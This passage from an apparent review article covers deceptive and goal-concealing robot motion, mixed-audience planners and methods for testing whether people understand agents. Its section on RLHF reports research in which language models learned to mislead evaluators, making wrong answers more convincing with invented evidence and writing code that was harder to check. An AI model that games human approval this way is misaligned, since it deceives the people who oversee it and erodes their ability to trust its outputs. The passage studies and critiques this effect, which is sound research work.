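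A decoy also wears out. In the last study, 51 people watched six movements and learned the real goal after each guess. The decoy fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, the decoy was significantly less deceptive than the ambiguous path. If there are only two goals and the robot always suggests the wrong one, an observer who has noticed this knows exactly where it is going. (Such a robot would get full marks on the information-based reward for agents that reveal their goals.)

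The robot that deceived people most overall used a decoy in the first round and then chose at random between decoys and legible motion. In the sequence people saw, it misled them in four of the six rounds, yet they kept believing it. The evidence that it was the most deceptive overall is weaker than it looks, because the published statistics seem to count each person's six answers as if they came from six people.

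Deceptive motion is useful in sport and games, and the researchers mention physical therapy, where a misleading display can get patients to exert more force. A robot can also use the calculation to check whether it is about to mislead someone accidentally. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes an algorithm that decides whether a social situation warrants deception, then chooses an action based on a model of the individual it is trying to deceive.

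### Plans that protect privacy

Concealing a goal can be legitimate. For example, a hospital robot might be taking medicine to one of three rooms, and visitors in the corridor shouldn't learn which patient the medicine is for.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe concealing a goal as the inverse of legible planning. A plan is "k-ambiguous" if at least k goals remain consistent with what the observer sees. Suppose a robot's route to room 1 would also suit room 2, its route to room 2 would also suit room 3, and its route to room 3 would also suit room 1. Each route is then 2-ambiguous.

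However, a visitor who has a copy of the planner can run it for each room and check which one produces the route she saw. A secure planner prevents this by producing the same visible behaviour for every goal in a set that includes the real one. The visitor then learns nothing about which of those goals is real, even if she knows exactly how the planner works.

The robot must eventually reach its destination, so if the visitor can see all three doors, the planner can only delay her finding out which room it is. Lasting concealment requires part of the route to be out of her sight. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that the concealment methods they surveyed mostly assume the observer shares the agent's model of the task. If the visitor wrongly thinks the robot can't open one of the doors, she will rule out a room that the planner is using as a decoy.

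### Being legible to some people and not to others

A nurse in the same corridor may need to know where the medicine is going. In February 2026, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, introduced a planner for such mixed audiences. Each observer has a region she can see and a motive M between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The aim is to find the path that maximises

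sum over friendly observers of M × L + sum over hostile observers of |M| × (1 − L)

where L is the legibility score of the part of the path that the observer can see.

Every observer in this model reasons the same way, so the planner can treat two people differently only if they see different things. Suppose a friendly observer with a motive of 1 and a hostile one with a motive of −0.25 see the same part of the path. The total is L + 0.25 × (1 − L), or 0.25 + 0.75L, so the best path is the most legible one. If the hostile observer has the larger weight instead, the best path is the least legible one.

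The DUBIOUS planner starts with a straight line, tries random variations and moves towards the ones that score better. It can either suggest a decoy to hostile observers or stay out of their sight. The table shows legibility scores in three scenes with one friendly and one hostile observer.

| Scene | Observer | Straight path | Decoy strategy | Avoidance strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap, equal weights | Friendly | 0.438 | 0.539 | 0.540 |
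| | Hostile | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0 |
| One view inside the other, friendly observer counts four times as much | Friendly | 0.431 | 0.390 | not shown |
| | Hostile | 0.442 | 0.400 | not shown |
| One view inside the other, hostile observer counts four times as much | Friendly | 0.442 | 0.369 | not shown |
| | Hostile | 0.431 | 0.368 | not shown |

The planner did well where the two observers' views only partly overlapped, because it could signal to the friendly observer where the hostile one couldn't see. The model overstates this success because it gives every goal a probability of zero if an observer has seen nothing, whereas a real person could still guess.

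When one observer's view lay inside the other's, the path became less legible to both, even when the friendly observer counted four times as much. The planner started from a straight path, which scores 0.57 in that scene by the problem's formula, and ended with a worse one, which scores 0.54. This is probably because the planner doesn't maximise the formula directly. It uses a score that rewards belief in the decoy, which isn't the same as doubt about the true goal.

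The paths also become more extreme the longer the planner runs, which is the problem that the trust region was meant to solve for legible motion. Yammanuru and colleagues stop the planner after a fixed number of rounds. All their observers are simulated, and the planner knows in advance what each one can see and which side it is on. They leave communication between observers, such as the hospital visitor asking the nurse, for later work.

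### Misleading people without meaning to

A system can also learn to mislead people without being designed to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. This rewards the language model for what people believe about its answers, even if those beliefs are wrong.

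*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared each of two small models before and after RLHF. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for a human check. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the evaluators' judgments.

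| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

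An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than chance when there are only two possible answers. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. A system can also gain approval by becoming less legible. The programs became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

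When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up caused much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages. The question-answering model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When they repeated the general-preference training with complete passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

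This undermines the claim that ordinary training produces the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect disappears. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result.

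That version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. On that reading, the experiment shows what can happen when whoever gives the rewards can't check the answers. The critics accept that this risk is real, and say that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. The prover-verifier experiments are further evidence of the risk, since the prover's accuracy collapsed when the researchers rewarded it only for being convincing.

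### Is legible behaviour manipulation?

A legible robot also moves in a way meant to change what an observer believes, and the observer may not notice. In the tea-order study, some people described the legible motion as direct when it was not. If manipulation means using a model of someone's reasoning to steer their beliefs without their noticing, legible motion can be manipulative.

But that definition is too broad. It covers a teacher who picks the clearest example for her pupils and a driver who brakes early to show a pedestrian that the car is stopping. Both steer someone's beliefs, but few people would call them manipulative, because they give that person better evidence for something true. A designer might therefore accept behaviour that meets three conditions: what it conveys is true, the agent could tell the observer its method, and success depends on whether the observer's belief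 is correct, not on how confident she is.

Requiring the content to be true rules out decoys, but the requirement has to cover everything the observer is likely to conclude. The car that flashed its headlights while joining a queue was slowing down, but people took the signal to mean it was letting them cross. The robot that lifted heavy blocks to match people's expectations left them thinking all the blocks were light. An explicable plan can therefore fail the requirement without anyone intending to deceive. A legible swing can also fail it if it conveys the right goal but makes the observer think there is an obstacle in the way.

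A good test of a simple signal is whether it still works when the observer knows the method. A legible swing becomes more informative when the observer knows it is a signal, while a constant decoy stops working. A secure privacy plan also passes, as it should, because the visitor can know that the robot is hiding its destination and still not learn where it is going.

The robot that mixed decoys with legible motion is a harder case. In theory, it could announce that it lies half the time and its opponent would still do no better than chance. In the experiment, the robot did even better because people hadn't been told and kept trusting it. The condition should therefore be that the behaviour would work as well after disclosure, not just that it would still work. Even then, a feint in a game seems acceptable when both players have agreed to rules that allow it.

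Scoring an agent on whether people's beliefs are correct addresses the problem with approval training, and the results of Wen and colleagues support this approach. The legibility score already rewards belief in the robot's true goal. But the robot calculates that belief from its own observer model, which can be wrong, as it was about the most exaggerated path in the trust-region study. To score correct belief properly, a designer has to ask people what they believe.

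The three conditions together still don't address which beliefs matter. A shop's robot could truthfully show customers the advantages of the shop's own brand, tell them how it chose what to show, and test whether they had understood. It would meet all three conditions even if the customers never learned of a better product on the next shelf.

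## Measuring whether people understood

A designer who wants to know what people concluded from an agent's behaviour can calculate it from an observer model, ask them, or watch what they do next. These measures often give different results, so a method can look successful on one and useless on another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations of explanations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with a system's help. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as guessing a classifier's label from a highlighted photograph. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a calculated proxy, such as the length of an explanation, instead of testing people. Each level costs less than the one before but provides weaker evidence. They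 thought proxies were most suitable once tests with people had shown that they work, or when such tests would be premature or unethical.

The same division applies to studies of robots. Having people guess a dot's goal on a screen is a human-grounded test, and having them fill tea orders with a robot is closer to a real task. The diffusion models with adjustable legibility have had only functionally grounded tests.

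### Scores from the observer model

The easiest measure to obtain is the observer model's own estimate of what people will believe. For the two reaches that Dragan and Srinivasa filmed with the robot HERB, the model gave the exaggerated path a legibility score of 0.67 and the direct path 0.63. They calculated predictability as exp(−cost), which gave the direct path 0.54 (cost 0.62) and the exaggerated path 0.42 (cost 0.87). People's guesses agreed with the model about legibility, but their expectations of HERB did not match the model's predictability scores.

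If the planner optimised the same score, a high value shows only that the optimisation worked. A mistake in the cost function or the list of goals affects both the behaviour and its evaluation, so the score can't reveal it.

### Guessing the goal against the clock

In the usual test of legible motion, people stop a video as soon as they think they know the goal, and then name it. Dragan and Srinivasa combined time and accuracy in a single score, which is 0 for a wrong guess and higher for a right guess the earlier it comes. They give an average of 2.5 for random guesses at random times, which fits a scale that falls steadily from 10 at the start of the video to 0 at the end. Half of the random guesses would be right, and those would average 5. On that scale, someone who recognises the goal a quarter of the way through gets 7.5.

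The score favours early answers. With two possible goals, a person who guesses at random as soon as the video starts will average 5, while a viewer who waits until 60 percent of the movement is over and is always right will score 4.

Scoring a wrong guess as 0 also assumes that the viewer would never change her mind, although everyone knows the goal once the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore estimated each viewer's chance of being right at each moment, assuming that it starts at 50 percent and moves linearly to 100 percent if she answers correctly or 0 if she answers wrongly. After a wrong answer, it rises linearly to 100 percent by the end of the video. Suppose one viewer answers correctly after 40 percent of the video and another answers wrongly after 20 percent. At the 60 percent mark, the first viewer's chance is 100 percent and the second's is 50 percent, so the average is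 75 percent.

Neither calculation can show confusion in the middle of a movement if people answer at the start. Suppose a dot sets off sharply to the right and then continues well past the right-hand goal. A viewer who stops the video after two seconds and answers "right" gets a high score but never sees the part that might have made her doubt her answer. The straight-line estimate counts her as certain for the rest of the movement. Most viewers of the widest paths in the trust-region study answered this early.

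The follow-up study avoided this by asking everyone at a fixed time, the halfway point. The researchers combined people's confidence, rated from 1 to 7, with their accuracy, so that a confident wrong answer counted against the path. One simple way is to count confidence as negative when the answer is wrong. If eight people out of ten are right, two are wrong and all have a confidence of 5, the average is 3. It is also 3 if all ten are right with a confidence of 3, so researchers should also report accuracy and confidence separately.

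A fixed-time question measures understanding only at the moment the researcher picks. To cover a whole movement, the researcher needs either several groups who each see a different length of it or a continuous response, like the pointer Zhao and colleagues used.

### Predicting new cases

A test of simulatability measures how well people can predict a system's output on new cases after seeing its explanations. If people correctly predict 12 of 20 outputs without explanations and 15 of 20 with them, the gain is 15 percentage points.

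People have to be tested on new cases because an explanation can give away the answer it explains. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructed a language model to end its justifications with its yes-or-no answer, which anyone could repeat without understanding the reasons for it. The study therefore concerns counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer helps people predict the model's answer to an altered question.

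The gain also depends on the mix of cases, as it did in the photograph experiments. If a system is right 90 percent of the time, a person who always expects it to be right will correctly predict 90 percent of its answers.

Some studies test the same people with and without explanations. In the study planned for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predict an agent's next move without an explanation, then predict it again with explanations from three methods. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but the later predictions also benefit from another look at the same case. A control group that predicted repeatedly without explanations would show how much repetition alone helps.

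Testing people before and after an explanation has a similar problem. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) assessed people's understanding of a topic before and after they discussed it with a language model for up to 15 minutes. The first test shows what people already knew, but they may also learn from it what to look for in the conversation.

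### Acting on what they understood

In a joint task, researchers can use people's actions to infer what they understood. If a person used to reach for the right ingredients 3 seconds after the robot started moving and now does so after 2, her coordination time has fallen by a third.

A person who gives the right answer may have found it some other way than by understanding the robot's motion. In the tea-order study by Dragan and colleagues, one participant noticed that the robot fetched the cups in the same order each time. By his third round he hardly needed to watch it, and he coordinated almost immediately even though that round used the misleading functional motion. Changing the order every round would have prevented this.

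A measure can also fail because the task prevents it from varying independently. The researchers recorded how long the person and the robot were moving at the same time, expecting people to wait for the functional motion to finish. But people started while the robot was still moving, and the robot always took longer than they did, so the measure only captured how long people spent gathering ingredients.

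When a system gives advice, researchers can count how often people rely on it appropriately. Suppose the advice is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a person follows 72 of the 80 correct pieces of advice and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making the right choice in 82 cases. Someone who follows all the advice makes the right choice in 80, which looks almost as good. Researchers can see the difference only if they calculate separate rates for correct and wrong advice, because the first person accepts 50 percent of the wrong advice and the second accepts all of it.

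Even these rates count agreement as reliance, although a person who would have given the same answer unaided hasn't relied on the advice. Researchers can ask for her own answer first, then show her the advice and count only the cases where it differs from her answer. But she may then defend her first answer, whereas in ordinary use she would see the advice straight away.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to add to a study, but they record how well people think they understood. Two of the four statements in the tea-order study's legibility questionnaire were that it was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for and that the robot could reason about how to make this easier. The second measures people's opinion of the robot's mind rather than their own understanding. The average rating for ease rose from 6 with predictable motion to 6.61 with legible motion, while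 the rating for reasoning hardly changed (5.11 and 5.27).

People's answers to the four statements were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .95 (the closer alpha is to 1, the more the answers rise and fall together). But consistent answers can all reflect the same general impression of the robot.

In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) set out to build a standard questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). They wrote 64 statements covering four qualities: explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", which is how well the other three help a person form a mental model of the robot. People rate each statement from 1 to 7.

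In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot heading for its charging station. The robot's explainability, legibility and predictability were each high or low, depending on the story. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, and dropped statements that fitted no group clearly or repeated others. This left 26 statements in three groups, which they named Illegibility (10 statements), Explainability (7) and Predictability (9). Meta-understanding did not form a group of its own.

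The table shows how strongly each change to the story affected the scores, measured by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What the story varied | Illegibility score | Explainability score | Predictability score | All 26 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | .13 | .23 | .12 | .18 |
| Predictability | .07 | .04 | .07 | .08 |
| Legibility | .03 | .02 | .02 | .03 |

All these effects were statistically significant, so the scale responded to all three changes, but it doesn't separate them well. Explanations affected the Illegibility score about four times as much as legibility did, possibly because still pictures can't show much legible behaviour. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that any change in transparency mostly affects the Explainability score, but their figures show this only for explanations.

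In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a real robot, Pepper, behaving transparently or not, and answered in English, German or Italian. Overall scores differed by about two standard deviations between the videos, a very large effect. The three groups of statements fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German answers less well. People who answer in different languages may also use the rating scale differently, so researchers should be wary of comparing average scores across languages.

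*Scientific Reports* accepted a revised version, *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025), and released the researchers' replies to reviewers with it. One reviewer suspected that the Illegibility statements grouped together because of their wording, since eight of the ten are negative, such as "I am unsure what the robot does". The researchers tested a model that sorted all the statements into positive and negative ones, and it fitted poorly. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain part of it. In all three languages, the Illegibility and Predictability scores had a correlation of .81, so people hardly separated two qualities that roboticists define as opposite in direction.

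Another reviewer asked whether the scale was needed, given how closely its scores followed those for trust and acceptance. The researchers replied that the videos had changed transparency scores much more (1.99 standard deviations) than trust in the robot's performance (0.73) or acceptance (0.44). This is good evidence that the scale measures more than how much people like the robot. But neither experiment asked people to predict what the robot would do, so the scores may not reflect real understanding.

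The scale's developers acknowledge that they haven't validated it with people who met a robot in person, and no independent team appears to have published a validation. *SHRIMP* (2026), which concerns robot task plans, used six of the scale's 26 statements. Four came from the Illegibility group and one from each of the others, although the developers had warned against measuring a complex quality with a single question.

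Older questionnaires were often developed less rigorously. The HRI Scale Database rates how well each questionnaire's development met a set of guidelines. The collaborative fluency questionnaire, the source of the fluency and trust questions in the tea-order study, scores 46 out of 100. Godspeed, which covers impressions such as likeability, scores 23. The database did not list TOROS in July 2026.

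Even a carefully built questionnaire can miss a misunderstanding. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach point out in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* that people who don't understand what a technology is doing may not feel that anything is missing. When Schreiter and colleagues moved their experiment from online videos to a museum, the legibility score fell by nearly half, but the score for how easy the messages were to understand fell only from 3.33 to 2.95. People also rated the red light for a blocked path easier to understand than the humanoid's spoken request (3.98 against 3.49), although the light did not indicate that anything was in the way.

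### Participants and comparisons

Much of the evidence comes from people watching videos. For these viewers, a wrong guess has no consequences, there is no other task to do and the view is usually clear. The museum result suggests that they may understand the robot better than people who meet it. They may also understand it less well, because they can't walk round it or learn from working with it.

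Another common weakness is relying on small groups of students. The study of language models' self-explanations recruited 28 volunteers, all students from bachelor's to doctoral level. Eighteen gave the highest rating for their familiarity with language models, and most were interested in AI research. They may read an explanation quite differently from a customer who has never thought about how such a model works.

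Small samples also miss effects that would matter in practice. Suppose an explanation raises correct predictions from 60 to 70 percent. If each person makes one prediction, a study needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Asking each person more questions helps less than it seems. If 20 people answer 10 questions each, and one person's answers have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the 200 answers are worth about 54 independent ones:

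200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

The tea-order and deceptive-motion studies seem to have ignored this.

The choice of comparison can affect a study's result as much as the method being tested. HIGHLIGHTS clips had a much larger advantage over clips from the start of the Ms Pac-Man game than over random clips. The random clips are the fairer comparison, since producing them takes no special method. The functional motion in the tea-order study was also an easy comparison to beat.

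### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as simulated users. *ConSim* (2025) had GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models predict a classifier's answers from explanations. The paper says that simulated users allow much larger experiments but don't replace people, and it cites earlier work in which conclusions from simulated users tended to agree with those from human studies.

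That agreement is useful for ranking methods, but it doesn't show how well people would do. Suppose simulated users correctly predict 90, 85 and 80 percent of a system's answers with three kinds of explanation, and people correctly predict 60, 58 and 50 percent. The order is the same, but if people get 60 percent right with no explanation, none of the three helps them. The simulated learners that Lage and colleagues used were far more accurate than people who saw the same summaries.

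*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people on a task that tested how well algorithms could learn a participant's preferences in writing style over repeated interactions. GPT-4o did not simulate the people accurately, and its writing and judgements showed hints of bias and a lack of depth. Gröner and Chiou present the study as a case analysis of problems in method and design, not as a verdict on simulated participants.

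Their task concerned preferences, not understanding an agent, and GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026. A newer model might imitate people better, but it might also be a worse substitute if it uses clues that most people miss. A model's general ability therefore doesn't show whether it is a good substitute. Researchers have to compare its answers and mistakes with people's on the same task.

### What a sound evaluation would contain

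Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses understand a delivery robot well enough to work around it. The researchers must first decide what the nurses need to know, such as which side the robot will pass on, which room it is going to and whether it is stuck. They then choose situations that include faults and misleading movements, because a test with only successful deliveries can't show whether nurses notice a failure.

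The participants should be nurses in a real corridor with other work to do. The baseline should be the best simple alternative, perhaps a robot that moves efficiently and displays its destination in words. Simulated users can help eliminate poor designs beforehand.

In some trials, the researchers stop the robot at moments fixed in advance and ask the nurse what it will do next and how sure she is. Her answer options include "none of these". In other trials, they leave the robot running and record when she steps aside, waits or intervenes, since stopping to ask would disturb what she does. A questionnaire at the end can measure whether she felt comfortable, but not whether she understood the robot. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether she has learned how the robot usually behaves or has stopped paying attention to it.

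The researchers should base the number of nurses they recruit on the smallest improvement that would matter to the hospital, publish the analysis plan in advance, and account for which answers came from the same nurse. They should also record what the robot's observer model predicts the nurses will conclude in each situation. The designer could then compare those predictions with the nurses' answers to see which of the model's assumptions to change.
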